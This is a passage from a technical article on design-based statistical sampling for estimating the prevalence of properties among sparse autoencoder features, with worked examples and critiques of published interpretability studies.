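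### Features that split, combine or repeat

Counting alive features treats each one as a separate thing, which is questionable when several of them overlap in meaning. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their smallest dictionary, two in the next and eleven more specific ones in the largest. This is called feature splitting, and it can change a property's prevalence even though the model stays the same. For example, a dictionary might have ten features, one of which is about San Francisco. If a larger dictionary keeps the other nine and splits that one into eleven, the share of features about San Francisco rises from 10 to 55 per cent.

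Larger dictionaries can also combine concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* gives the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six features, half of them for colours. A larger one might learn nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square", because it then needs only one active feature per object instead of two. Every feature in the larger dictionary represents both a colour and a shape, so the share of "colour features" goes from 50 per cent to 100 if the definition includes features that also represent shape, and to 0 if it excludes them. The paper also finds such combinations in real dictionaries, where a feature for Einstein breaks down into parts that include "scientist" and "Germany". It concludes that no dictionary size is correct for every purpose.

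One response is to merge near-duplicates and count distinct directions. Similarity is usually measured by the cosine between directions, but there is no standard cut-off for merging. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* used 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma 2, after exploring the data, to decide whether a feature in one SAE had a counterpart in another. If researchers merge features in chains, so that A joins C because both resemble B, a group can contain very different directions. At a cut-off of 0.7, A and C can each be about 46 degrees from B, so they could be at right angles.

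Merging can also leave the count dependent on dictionary size. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small SAEs on points around a circle, which is a single underlying two-dimensional feature. The SAEs covered the circle with however many features they had, each responding to one arc. If 24 features are evenly spaced, neighbours have a cosine of 0.97, and chained merging at 0.7 correctly reduces them to one. With four features, neighbours are at right angles and the same rule leaves four. It is still unclear whether large SAEs use many features to represent shapes like this. When Michaud and colleagues also let the feature's strength vary, which they consider more realistic, the SAEs soon stopped benefiting from extra features.

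Near-duplicate features seem uncommon in at least some language-model dictionaries. Michaud and colleagues examined SAEs from one layer of Gemma-2-2B and found that some had between 10 and 100 features whose cosine similarity with their nearest neighbour was above 0.97. In the SAE they investigated further, which had about 262,000 features, all of those neighbours were dead over more than 250 million tokens, so removing dead features would have removed these duplicates. An SAE trained on an image classifier had a much higher proportion of close pairs.

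Repetition is a bigger problem when the frame covers several layers, because a model can carry the same concept from one layer to the next. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) tried to build multi-layer dictionaries by joining single-layer ones, but the joined dictionaries contained features from different layers for more or less the same concept. They solved this by working upwards from the earliest layer and, for each feature they selected, removing the most similar features in later layers. A prevalence survey could do the same or report each layer separately. Separate reporting is often better anyway. Arad and colleagues found mostly near-zero output scores in the first half of the layers and much higher ones in the last third, so a single figure for the whole model describes few of its layers well.

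### Weighting by activity or effect

So far every feature in the population has counted equally. That is the right choice for some questions, but a feature that is active on every tenth token and one that is active on every millionth do not matter equally to someone monitoring a model. Giving feature $i$ a weight $w_i$ leads to a weighted prevalence:

$$\pi_w = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, y_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

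As before, $y_i$ is 1 if the feature has the property and 0 if it doesn't. Setting every weight to 1 gives the share of all features that have the property, and setting the weights of dead features to 0 gives the share among live ones. Weighting each feature by 1 divided by the size of its group of near-duplicates counts distinct directions, since each group then counts once. If only some members of a group have the property, the group contributes the fraction that do.

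If $w_i$ is the feature's firing rate, meaning the fraction of tokens on which it is active, $\pi_w$ is the share of all activations that come from features with the property. It is easiest to calculate in this form:

$$\pi_w = \pi \times \frac{\text{average weight of features with the property}}{\text{average weight of all features}}$$

Suppose again that 20 per cent of alive features have the property, and that they fire at a fifth of the average rate. Then they account for only $0.20 \times 0.20 = 0.04$, or 4 per cent, of activations.

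Differences in firing rate this large are common. Michaud and colleagues ranked the features of two Gemma Scope dictionaries by how often they fire. Their fitted slopes imply that the 100th most frequent feature fires about 30 times as often as the 10,000th in the dictionary of 16,000 features, and about 14 times as often in the dictionary of 32,000. A share weighted by firing therefore depends heavily on the most frequent features, and a survey that tests only a few of them will estimate it poorly.

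Weighting each feature by its effect, for example by the average size of the change when a researcher ablates it, gives the share of measured influence that belongs to features with the property. This is often the most relevant figure for safety. However, the effects of ablating features one at a time may not add up to the effect of ablating them together, so the weights do not divide the model's behaviour into separate shares. The result is also nearly circular if the property is itself about effects, because features that "change the output when removed" will always account for nearly all of the total change, however few there are.

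An example dictionary can show how much these populations differ. Suppose it has 100,000 coordinates, of which 35,000 are dead, and 13,000 of the alive features have the property. These 13,000 form groups of four near-duplicates, while the other alive features are all distinct. The 13,000 also fire at a fifth of the average rate but have twice the average effect.

| Population | Share with the property | Question it answers |
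|---|---|---|
| All coordinates | 13% | How much of the dictionary's capacity went to features like this? |
| Alive features | 20% | How often will someone who inspects working features meet one? |
| Distinct directions | 6% | How much of the variety in the dictionary do they make up? |
| Alive features weighted by firing | 4% | Of all the activations on this text, how many come from them? |
| Alive features weighted by effect | 40% | How much of the measured influence on the output is theirs? |

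All five figures are correct, and any of them could support a headline such as "features with this property are common". For most claims about what a dictionary contains, alive features are the best default, because counting them requires checking only which features fire, not judging how similar they are. Distinct directions are more informative in principle, but 12 million features form about 72 trillion pairs to compare, and the answer still depends on the similarity cut-off. Anyone studying what a model does on real traffic should weight features by firing or effect and state which text they used.

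A complete estimand is long but simple, such as "the share of features in this dictionary, among those active at least once in these 10 million tokens, whose ablation shifts the next-token probabilities by a total of at least 0.01, averaged over 50 passages on which the feature is active". This estimand excludes any underlying features that the dictionary failed to capture, and it requires a rule for features with fewer than 50 such passages. Two research groups that use the same full definition and sample the same dictionary should get the same answer, apart from chance and errors in their tests.

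## Drawing a random sample of features

Once a researcher has defined an estimand, the safe way to estimate it that takes the least work is to test a randomly chosen subset of the features. In probability sampling, every feature on the sampling frame has a known, nonzero chance of entering the sample, called its inclusion probability. Design-based inference is estimation that relies only on these probabilities.

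This approach treats each $y_i$ as a fixed 1 or 0, and only the draw is random. The researcher therefore doesn't have to assume anything about how the property is spread through the dictionary. The method works even if the property is concentrated in a few hundred similar features or becomes steadily more common as firing rate increases. The statistician Jerzy Neyman laid the foundations in 1934. According to *Sample survey theory and methods*, a history of the field published by Statistics Canada, Neyman showed that confidence intervals from large enough samples miss the true value no more often than their stated error rate, "whatever the unknown properties of the population".

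In Meng's identity, the error is proportional to $\rho$, the correlation between being in the sample and having the property. If every feature has the same chance of being drawn, $\rho$ averages zero over the possible draws, and its typical size is $1/\sqrt{N-1}$, where $N$ is the number of features in the dictionary. For a dictionary of 65,536 features, that is about 0.004, compared with the 0.05 assumed earlier for hand-picked features.

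### Simple random samples

In a simple random sample, every set of $n$ features is equally likely, so each feature has an inclusion probability of $n/N$. In practice, the researcher numbers the features, fixes a random seed and has a computer draw $n$ numbers without repeats. The estimate $\hat\pi$ is the share of the sample that has the property, and its standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is approximately

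$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)\frac{\hat\pi(1-\hat\pi)}{n-1}}$$

The factor $1-n/N$ is the finite-population correction. It shrinks the standard error as the sample covers more of the population, and reaches zero when the researcher has tested every feature. When the sample is a small fraction of the dictionary, the correction hardly matters, and precision depends almost entirely on how many features the researcher tests. For example, if 60 of 300 sampled features have the property, the estimate is 20 per cent and the standard error is 2.3 percentage points, whether the dictionary has 65,536 features or 34 million.

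The population is often the alive features, but the researcher may not know in advance which features are alive. The researcher can draw from all coordinates and discard the dead ones, because the remaining features are a random sample of the alive ones. The only drawback is a smaller sample. In a dictionary where 65 per cent of features are dead, 300 draws leave about 105 alive features.

A sampled feature has to stay in the sample even if it is awkward to test, for example because it activates on too few passages or gives an ambiguous result. Replacing it with an easier one brings back the selection bias that the random draw was meant to remove. How the feature counts depends on the estimand's rule for such cases.

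### Intervals, sample sizes and samples with no hits

The usual 95 per cent interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This works well for 60 hits in 300, but not for 3 hits in 300, where it runs from −0.1 to 2.1 per cent. The Wilson interval avoids impossible values. It contains every value of $\pi$ for which the observed share would lie within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from that value of $\pi$ and not from the observed share. Solving for the two ends, with $z = 1.96$, gives

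$$\frac{\hat\pi + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat\pi(1-\hat\pi)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 3 hits in 300, the interval is 0.3 to 2.9 per cent. For 60 hits, it is 15.9 to 24.9 per cent, almost the same as the usual interval. This formula leaves out the finite-population correction, so the interval is slightly too wide when the sample is a large part of the dictionary.

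If no sampled feature has the property, the usual interval has zero width, which wrongly implies certainty that its prevalence is zero. An upper bound can instead be calculated directly. If a share $\pi$ of features have the property, the chance that $n$ random features all lack it is about $(1-\pi)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives an upper bound on $\pi$ of about $3/n$. Finding the property in 0 of 300 features therefore means, with 95 per cent confidence, that its prevalence is below about 1 per cent. The upper end of the Wilson interval is slightly higher, at 1.3 per cent, because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5 per cent for error on each side. With a bound of 1 per cent, up to about 650 features in a dictionary of 65,536 could still have the property, as could up to about 120,000 of the 12 million alive features in Anthropic's largest dictionary.

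The sample size that a researcher needs depends on the type of precision. To estimate a share near 50 per cent to within 5 percentage points, 385 features are enough, and 1,068 will do for 3 points. Rare properties usually call for relative precision, because "1 per cent, give or take 5 points" says very little. The number of features needed to get within a fraction $r$ of the true share is

$$n = \frac{z^2(1-\pi)}{r^2\,\pi}$$

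which grows roughly in proportion to $1/\pi$. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, worked this out for social media platforms that need to estimate how many harmful posts their filters miss. Getting within 20 per cent of the true share takes 865 labelled posts if the share is 10 per cent, 9,508 if it is 1 per cent and 95,941 if it is 0.1 per cent.

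The last figure exceeds the size of a 65,536-feature dictionary. With the finite-population correction, the required sample falls to about 39,000 features, or 59 per cent of the dictionary. A researcher who needs a sample that large might as well test every feature, or find a better design than simple random sampling.

### Unequal chances and the Horvitz-Thompson estimator

Better designs usually make some features more likely to be drawn than others. For instance, a researcher may want more of the features that fire often, because they are few but important. The unweighted share of sampled features that have the property is then biased towards the share among the features more likely to be drawn.

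Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, gave the standard correction, which is to count each sampled feature as one divided by its inclusion probability. A feature with a 1 in 250 chance of entering the sample stands for 250 features. Let $q_i$ be the inclusion probability of feature $i$, and let $R_i$ again be 1 if the feature is in the sample and 0 if it is not. The estimator is

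$$\hat\pi_{HT} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{R_i\, y_i}{q_i}$$

The sum covers the whole dictionary, but features outside the sample contribute zero, so the researcher never needs their $y_i$. To see that the estimator is unbiased, note that $R_i$ is 1 with probability $q_i$ and 0 otherwise, so its average over all possible draws is $q_i$. Everything else in the formula is fixed. The average of the estimator is therefore

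$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{q_i\, y_i}{q_i} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i = \pi$$

The inclusion probabilities cancel for any values of $y_i$, provided every probability is above zero. A feature that can never enter the sample contributes nothing to any estimate. If a survey draws only from features with a clear label, for example, the estimate will be too low by the combined contribution of the unlabelled features that have the property.

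An unbiased estimator is right on average, but any single estimate can be far off. Penn State's *Unequal Probability Sampling* illustrates this with three farms that produce 11, 6 and 25 units of wheat, 42 in total. A researcher draws two farms with replacement, using unequal probabilities. The Horvitz-Thompson estimate of the total ranges from 17 to 55 across the possible samples, but its average, weighted by each sample's probability, is exactly 42. The spread of the estimates depends on the probabilities the researcher chooses.

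### Stratifying by activation frequency

Stratification is often the most useful way to draw the sample. It divides the features into non-overlapping groups, or strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. Activation frequency is a convenient basis for the groups because it can be measured for every feature in a single pass over a body of text, and many mechanistic properties plausibly depend on it.

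Take a dictionary of 65,536 features in three frequency bands. A researcher draws 200 features from each band and tests all 600.

| Band | Features | Sampled | With the property | Each sampled feature stands for | Estimated number with the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely active | 50,000 | 200 | 10 (5%) | 250 | 2,500 |
| Sometimes active | 13,000 | 200 | 40 (20%) | 65 | 2,600 |
| Often active | 2,536 | 200 | 100 (50%) | 12.68 | 1,268 |
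| Total | 65,536 | 600 | 150 (25%) | | 6,368 |

The raw share is 150 out of 600, or 25 per cent, while the Horvitz-Thompson estimate is 6,368 out of 65,536, or 9.7 per cent. The raw figure is more than twice as high because a third of the sample comes from the often-active band, which holds less than 4 per cent of the dictionary. Ignoring the weights would give a badly wrong answer even though the features within each band were drawn at random.

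Because the draws in different bands are independent, their variances (squared standard errors) add up. Suppose that band $h$ has $N_h$ features, that the researcher samples $n_h$ of them, and that a share $\hat\pi_h$ of these have the property. Writing $W_h = N_h/N$ for the band's share of the dictionary and $f_h = n_h/N_h$ for the fraction of the band sampled,

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\sum_h W_h^2\,(1-f_h)\,\frac{\hat\pi_h(1-\hat\pi_h)}{n_h-1}}$$

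In the example, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points, so the 95 per cent interval is about 7.2 to 12.3 per cent. A simple random sample of 600 features would have had a slightly smaller standard error of 1.2 points. Stratifying doesn't always improve precision. Here, the equal split used too many tests on the smallest band, which has little effect on the total.

Sampling each band in proportion to its size lowers the variance by $\frac{1}{n}\sum_h \frac{N_h}{N}(\pi_h - \pi)^2$ compared with simple random sampling, ignoring the finite-population correction (Zuev, 2013). The reduction is large when the bands have very different shares and zero when their shares are the same.

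Neyman allocation gives the lowest variance for a fixed number of tests. It sets

$$n_h = n \times \frac{N_h\,\sigma_h}{\sum_k N_k\,\sigma_k}$$

where $\sigma_h = \sqrt{\pi_h(1-\pi_h)}$ is the standard deviation of the property within band $h$. A band gets more tests if it is large or if its features are evenly split, and few if almost all of its features are alike. (The Russian statistician Tchuprow had derived the rule in 1923, but the paper came to light only after Neyman's.) If the shares in the example are the true ones, the designs compare as follows.

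| Design, 600 tests | Rarely active | Sometimes active | Often active | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 200 | 200 | 200 | 1.31 points |
| Simple random sample | about 458 | about 119 | about 23 | 1.20 points |
| Proportional | 458 | 119 | 23 | 1.13 points |
| Neyman | 376 | 180 | 44 | 1.08 points |

With Neyman allocation, 600 tests give about the same precision as 750 in a simple random sample. But the researcher doesn't know $\sigma_h$ before testing some features. Wei and colleagues estimate it from a small pilot sample in each stratum, after adding one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss to each pilot. Without this adjustment, a stratum with no hits in its pilot would have an estimated $\sigma_h$ of zero and would get no further tests, even if it were the largest.

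The best allocation also depends on what is being estimated. Suppose the researcher wants the share of activations that come from features with the property, and features in the three bands fire at average rates in the ratio 1 to 10 to 100. The often-active band then accounts for 58 per cent of all activations, and the best design draws about 400 of the 600 sampled features from it. An equal split is a reasonable compromise for estimating both the share of activations and the share of features, or for comparing the bands with each other.

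### Basu's elephants

Weighting by inverse probability can give very inaccurate estimates, as Basu (1971) argued in *The Circus Example*. A circus owner wants to know the total weight of 50 elephants but will weigh only one. The sensible plan is to weigh Sambo, who was of average weight three years ago, and multiply by 50. The circus statistician objects that this isn't random, so they agree to a draw in which Sambo has a 99 in 100 chance of being selected and each of the other 49 elephants has a 1 in 4,900 chance. The draw selects Sambo, so the Horvitz-Thompson estimate for the herd is Sambo's weight times 100/99, barely more than the weight of one elephant. If the draw had selected Jumbo, the biggest, the estimate would have been 4,900 times Jumbo's weight. The estimates average out to the true total over many draws, but each one is far from it.

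The same thing can happen when a researcher includes each feature independently, with a probability proportional to its firing rate, and then estimates the share of all features that have some property. If a feature with a 1 in 10,000 chance of inclusion is sampled and has the property, it counts as 10,000 features, which adds about 15 percentage points to the estimate in a dictionary of 65,536. A few more features like this could take the estimate above 100 per cent.

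Hájek's reply was to use a ratio. In its simplest form, the Hájek estimator divides by the estimated size of the population instead of the known size:

$$\hat\pi_{H} = \frac{\sum_i R_i\, y_i/q_i}{\sum_i R_i/q_i}$$

When a feature with a huge sampling weight enters the sample, it now raises the denominator as well as the numerator, so the estimate can't exceed 100 per cent. In the circus example, if Sambo is drawn, the ratio estimates the average elephant's weight as Sambo's and the total as 50 times that, which matches the owner's answer. If Jumbo were drawn instead, the estimate would be too high, but only by the same factor as Jumbo's weight exceeds the average.

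Hájek's ratio is slightly biased, though the bias shrinks as the sample grows, and it is usually still the better choice. *Inverse Probability Weighting* (Datta and Polson, 2026) lists three situations from a standard textbook in which the ratio has the lower variance: when the values are all close to the mean, when the sample size varies from draw to draw, and when large values go with small inclusion probabilities. In *Approximate Design-Based Intervals for Downsampled Cross-Sectional Market Aggregates* (2026), a study of financial data, the Horvitz-Thompson estimates were typically about twice as far from the truth as Hájek's, but their intervals were more reliable. In one setting, the Horvitz-Thompson intervals contained the true value 91.5 per cent of the time, against 84.9 per cent for Hájek's.

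Basu's example is also an objection to a bad design, which needlessly gave 49 elephants a chance of 1 in 4,900 each. Einbeck, Augustin and Singer, in *Smoothing, sampling, Basu's elephants*, recount Koop's suggestion at the time to set each elephant's probability in proportion to its old weight. The estimates would then be close to the truth whichever elephant was drawn. For features, a simple precaution is to set a minimum inclusion probability before the draw. Zong, Zhu and Zou (2018), in *Improved Horvitz-Thompson Estimator in Survey Sampling*, instead replace very small probabilities in the formula with a threshold value after the draw. This lowers the variance but adds some bias, whereas setting the minimum beforehand adds none.

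The worked example with three bands doesn't have this problem because the number of features drawn from each band is fixed. The weights therefore always add up to 65,536, and the Horvitz-Thompson and Hájek estimates are identical.

### Rare properties: a cheap screen, then an expensive test

If perhaps 1 or 2 per cent of features have a property, nearly all the features tested in a simple random sample will lack it. A screen that takes much less compute than the full test can direct more of the tests to features likely to have the property. If the property concerns the effects of ablation, the screen might be a gradient-based estimate of those effects, and the full test might be real ablations on many passages.

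Running the resource-intensive test only on features that pass the screen gives at best a lower bound, because the number of features that the screen wrongly rejected remains unknown. Testing a random sample of the rejected features too allows that number to be estimated.

Suppose a screen flags 2,000 of 65,536 features. The researcher tests 300 of the flagged features and finds that 150 have the property, which implies about 1,000 among all 2,000. The researcher also tests 700 of the 63,536 rejected features and finds 2 with the property. Each sampled feature in this group represents about 91, so these 2 add about 182 to the estimate. The estimated total is 1,182 features, or 1.8 per cent of the dictionary, and the screen missed about 15 per cent of them.

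The standard error is about 140 features, half that of a simple random sample of 1,000, so these 1,000 tests are as precise as about 3,750 random ones. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the rejected group, whose Wilson interval runs from about 50 features to about 660. Neyman allocation would therefore assign even more of the tests, about 770 out of 1,000, to features that the screen rejected. Nearly all of these features will lack the property, but a small error in the estimated share that have it changes the total the most.

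Strictly speaking, this is stratified sampling, with the screen's result defining the strata. It becomes two-phase sampling when the screen takes too much compute to run on the whole dictionary. The researcher might screen 100,000 features drawn at random from 12 million, then test separate random samples of those that passed and those that failed. A feature's inclusion probability is the product of its selection probabilities in the two phases. If the second phase takes 1 in 100 of the rejected features, each rejected feature tested represents $120 \times 100 = 12{,}000$ features in the dictionary.

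In 1946, Hansen and Hurwitz proposed mailing a questionnaire and then interviewing a random subsample of the people who didn't reply. Researchers could treat features with an inconclusive first test the same way. They would give a random subsample of these features a longer or stronger test, then use the results to estimate how common the property is among all the inconclusive ones.

A poor screen makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because the full test decides every case used in the estimate. Wei and colleagues stress this about their procedure, in which a language model scores all comments and people label a random sample within each band of scores. On a large set of news comments, the best version needed about half as many labels as simple random sampling. On six Reddit forums, where the model had been trained on a different forum, the reduction in labels was between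 15 and 42 per cent. The fourfold gain in the example above assumes an unusually good screen.

### Rare properties: following the neighbours

Adaptive cluster sampling suits cases where the features with a rare property are similar to each other. Thompson (1989), in *Adaptive Cluster Sampling*, developed it for problems such as surveying rare birds. Observers visit random sites. Whenever they find the species, they also search the neighbouring sites, and they repeat this at each new site where they find it. In Thompson's illustration, an initial sample of 10 squares out of 400 grows to 45.

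Two features could count as neighbours if the cosine similarity of their directions is above some cut-off. Thompson requires the relation to be symmetric, which rules out defining neighbours as, say, "the ten nearest features", because one feature can be among another's ten nearest without the reverse being true. The method appears to have no published use on model features.

The plain share in the final sample is badly biased, since finding one feature with the property brings in more. To correct for this, Thompson groups connected features that all have the property into a network. If any member of the network is in the initial sample, all of them end up in the final one, so with $m$ members and $n_1$ initial draws they share the inclusion probability

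$$q = 1 - \binom{N-m}{n_1}\bigg/\binom{N}{n_1}$$

The estimate includes features without the property only if they were in the initial sample, because their chance of being reached through a neighbour depends on networks that the researcher may not have fully observed.

The method can estimate quantities very efficiently. In an example where only 9 of the 400 squares contained objects, but some held more than 80, it was between 2.8 and 13.9 times as efficient as simple random sampling with the same expected number of squares. This advantage mostly disappears for a yes-or-no property. When Thompson recorded only whether objects were present, an initial sample of 10 squares gave a variance 1.7 times that of simple random sampling, and the method matched simple random sampling only when the initial sample reached 50 squares, an eighth of the region.

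Suppose a network of 40 similar features in a dictionary of 65,536 has the property, and the initial sample is 300. The chance that the sample includes at least one of the 40 is 16.8 per cent. If it does, the network adds $40/0.168$, or about 239, to the estimated total. A single hit in an ordinary random sample of 300 would add 218. The researcher has tested another 39 features, plus all their neighbours without the property, to get nearly the same estimate. The researcher also can't know in advance how many tests the survey will need.

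Adaptive sampling is therefore a poor way to estimate prevalence in a large dictionary, unless the features with the property form very large groups. It is better for estimating something that varies within a group, such as the total effect of a family of features, or for collecting many examples of a rare type while keeping a valid estimate from the initial sample.

### Counting every feature

Sampling features may be unnecessary if a computer can run the test. Ablating each of 65,536 features on 50 passages means processing about 3.3 million passages, which is feasible for a small model. Testing every feature makes the finite-population correction zero, so there is no sampling error over features. But the passages are usually still a sample of possible text, and a different 50 might give different results for features near the threshold.

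Counting every feature gives the exact proportion when the property is defined by the measurement itself. Examples are whether a feature is active at least once in a given 10 million tokens, and whether its direction has a cosine above 0.7 with another feature's. When the measurement stands in for something else, as when a language model judges whether a feature responds to a single concept, a full count removes the sampling error but does not reduce the test's own errors, which need a separate correction.

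An experiment by Wei and colleagues shows how large those errors can be. They applied a simple keyword filter to 1.7 million news comments, 5.9 per cent of which human annotators had judged toxic. The filter classified nearly 95 per cent of the comments correctly, but it flagged only 3.4 per cent of all comments as toxic, and more than two-fifths of those were not. It therefore underestimated prevalence by 2.5 percentage points, even though it was applied to every comment. A random sample of 1,000 comments with human labels would have given an estimate with a standard error of 0.7 points.

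The two approaches also work well together. The researcher runs the cheap test on every feature, runs the better test on a random sample, and uses the sample to estimate how far the full count is off. If $g_i$ is the cheap test's result for feature $i$, the combined estimate is

$$\hat\pi_D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{R_i\,(y_i - g_i)}{q_i}$$

Survey statisticians call this the difference estimator, and *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026) uses it to combine machine predictions with a limited number of labels. The second term is a Horvitz-Thompson estimate of the screening test's total error, so if the better test is correct, the result is unbiased however inaccurate the screening test is. In the screening example, the screening test flags 2,000 features. We estimate from the sample that 1,000 of those are false alarms and that the test missed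 182 features, so the estimate is again $2{,}000 - 1{,}000 + 182 = 1{,}182$.

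## Random samples and full counts already made

Interpretability researchers have tested random samples of features since at least 2023. Early studies sampled features to show that they are easier to interpret than neurons, so they mostly reported average scores. Some later studies report a share and the counts behind it, which is enough to calculate a confidence interval. The intervals for single shares below are 95 per cent Wilson intervals.

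### From average scores to shares

After presenting four hand-picked features, Bricken and colleagues asked how interpretable the rest were. From the 4,096 features in their main dictionary, they excluded 168 that did not activate on any of 100 million examples. They also excluded 292 that activated on fewer than one example in a million and had other unusual properties. That left 3,636 features, or 89 per cent of the dictionary.

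One of the authors, Adam Jermyn, then scored a random set of 162 features and neurons blind. The team divided each unit's activation range into 11 equal intervals, and Jermyn judged how well the examples in an interval fitted one overall hypothesis about the unit, scoring 412 intervals in total. This is a stricter test than reading only the strongest examples, but it takes a lot of work.

The median score was 12 for feature intervals and 0 for neurons, and Bricken and colleagues considered a feature quite interpretable if it scored above 8. At least half of the scored feature intervals therefore scored above 8, but the median doesn't give the exact share. Intervals from the same feature probably get similar scores, so the 412 intervals contain less information than 412 separately drawn features would.

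In 2024, Anthropic researchers made a similar comparison for Claude 3 Sonnet, using automated interpretation. The average score of 100 random features was significantly higher than that of 100 random neurons. The researchers also found that 82 per cent of a random subset of features from their dictionary of 1 million had no neuron in any earlier layer whose activations correlated with theirs above 0.3. They did not state the size of the subset alongside this result, so its precision is hard to judge. With 100 features, the interval would be 73.3 to 88.3 per cent, and with 1,000 it would be 79.5 to 84.3 per cent.

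### A share of the whole dictionary

Wang, Yang and colleagues give a more complete example in *Beyond Token Scale* (September 2026), which examined whether SAEs learn more meaningful features from the average activation over a passage than from single-token activations. They trained several dictionaries of 65,536 features on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, using the same billion tokens for each. They then drew 1,000 coordinates uniformly at random from each dictionary and kept all of them in the denominator. Counting only alive features would have given nearly the same result, because fewer than 0.025 per cent of coordinates (about 16) were inactive over a window of ten million tokens.

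They tested whether a feature is "high-level", meaning it responds to a concept or function rather than a surface pattern. For each coordinate, they gave the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash ten passages that strongly activated the coordinate, each from a different document held out from training. The prompt left out the type of SAE and the activation values. A coordinate passed if one concept explained at least six of the ten passages and no surface rule was enough to explain the pattern. Surface rules included exact words, fixed phrases, punctuation and named entities.

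In the dictionary trained to reconstruct passage averages, 348 of the 1,000 coordinates passed, or 34.8 per cent (interval 31.9 to 37.8). In a standard token-level dictionary, 172 passed, or 17.2 per cent (interval 15.0 to 19.7). Scaled up to 65,536 coordinates, these intervals give 21,000 to 25,000 high-level features in the first dictionary and 9,800 to 12,900 in the second.

Wang and colleagues write that the passage-level method "more than doubles" the share. The ratio in their samples is 2.02, with a 95 per cent interval of about 1.7 to 2.4, so the true ratio could be somewhat below 2. The difference of 17.6 percentage points, with an interval of about 14 to 21, is much larger than chance would explain. Their other dictionaries fit the same pattern. The share was 16.8 per cent for a second token-level method and between 29.5 and 34.4 per cent for three versions of a method that also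 predicts the neighbouring passage.

The 17.2 per cent figure excludes some interpretable token-level features, so it is not the share that are interpretable. A feature that responds only to one person's name has a clear meaning, but it fails this test because a named entity counts as a surface rule. The test is lenient in other ways. It uses only strong activations, where features tend to look more specific than they are, and includes no passages on which the feature is inactive. A feature for medical advice could therefore pass even if it stayed inactive on most medical advice.

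The intervals also assume that DeepSeek's judgements are correct. Wang and colleagues report no human check of these judgements and no error rate.

Another difficulty is knowing what share to expect from a dictionary that has learned very little. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) addresses this for automated interpretation scores by comparing trained SAEs with versions in which some components stay fixed at random values. It tests 200 random alive features from each. In one version, the encoder stays fixed, so training never adjusts what activates a feature. Roughly 30 per cent of its features still scored above 0.7, with an interval of about 24 to 37 per cent for a sample this size.

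A report that 30 per cent of features score above 0.7 would therefore be weak evidence of anything learned in training. As a related check, Bricken and colleagues trained a dictionary on a copy of their model with shuffled weights. Many of its features responded to a single token, and the researchers could not find sensible interpretations for the others. Wang and colleagues' rule against surface patterns should exclude single-token features. However, they do not report what share of features in a randomised dictionary counts as high-level, so it is unclear how much of their 17.2 or 34.8 per cent is due to training.

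### How much the pass mark matters

The choice of pass mark can change a share more than any plausible sampling error. Jedryszek and Crook (2026) provide a good example in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*. They used a dictionary of 2,048 features from the middle of Boltz-1, a model that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. They took features between the 20th and 60th percentiles of activation frequency, divided them into three equal bins, and sampled 50 from each. Because the bins and samples were equal in size, the raw share needs no weighting. They then removed nine features that fired too widely or too rarely, which left 141.

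In each trial, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 received five short stretches of protein, four from places where the feature fires and one intruder. Claude had to pick the intruder, so guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. Each feature had 24 to 54 trials.

Jedryszek and Crook counted a feature as interpretable if Claude was right in at least half of its trials. By this standard, 17 of the 141 features passed (12.1 per cent, interval 7.7 to 18.5). Their code also records whether Claude did significantly better than guessing, which it did for 61 features (43.3 per cent, interval 35.4 to 51.5). The second share is more than three times the first, although both come from the same features and answers.

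The stricter standard is also better for estimating prevalence, because the result of a significance test depends on the number of trials. If Claude's long-run accuracy on a feature were 25 per cent, the feature would probably fail the test after 42 trials, the median in this study, and almost certainly pass after 2,000. More trials would raise the share of features that pass, even if the features themselves did not change.

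Jedryszek and Crook checked their method on 20 features already known to respond to a particular amino acid. Claude found the intruder only 17 per cent of the time when its output was limited to 16 tokens, but 97 per cent of the time with 512 tokens. They had built this check only because an early pilot gave scores near chance for every feature, which made them suspicious. Without it, they could easily have concluded, because of the 16-token limit, that almost none of the dictionary was interpretable.

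These known features confirm that the test can detect a consistent amino acid, but not that it can detect anything subtler. A simple rule that compared only the amino acids in the five stretches was right in 36.3 per cent of the 5,640 trials, slightly more often than Claude at 34.3 per cent. Sixteen of the 17 features that passed with Claude also passed with this rule. Claude did no better than guessing in the 150 trials where the intruder's most common amino acid matched that of the genuine examples. The 12.1 per cent figure is therefore closer to the share of features with a consistent amino acid than to the share with a recognisable biological role.

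Jedryszek and Crook also checked written descriptions of the 17 features against protein databases and predicted structures. The amino acid named in the description was right for all 17. The checks supported the described context, such as a zinc-binding site, for 11 of the 16 features where they could test it, although two of the five failures were based on very few examples.

The 12.1 per cent figure also applies only to the chosen frequency band, which contains at most about 820 of the 2,048 features. In an earlier panel, Jedryszek and Crook had compared features that recur across training runs with features that don't, after matching the two groups on activation frequency, and found no difference in interpretability. They later realised that the matching had put both groups in a high-frequency band where almost no features were clearly interpretable. They report that they moved to lower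 frequencies partly because a separate analysis had shown a stronger link between recurrence and interpretability there.

The same data show what happens when researchers test only promising features. Of the 141 features, 17 met the study's threshold for recurring across training runs, and 9 of those passed. Someone who tested only those 17 would have reported a share of 53 per cent instead of 12. The filter kept 9 of the 17 features that passed the test and 8 of the 124 that failed, so the selection ratio $r$ from the odds formula is

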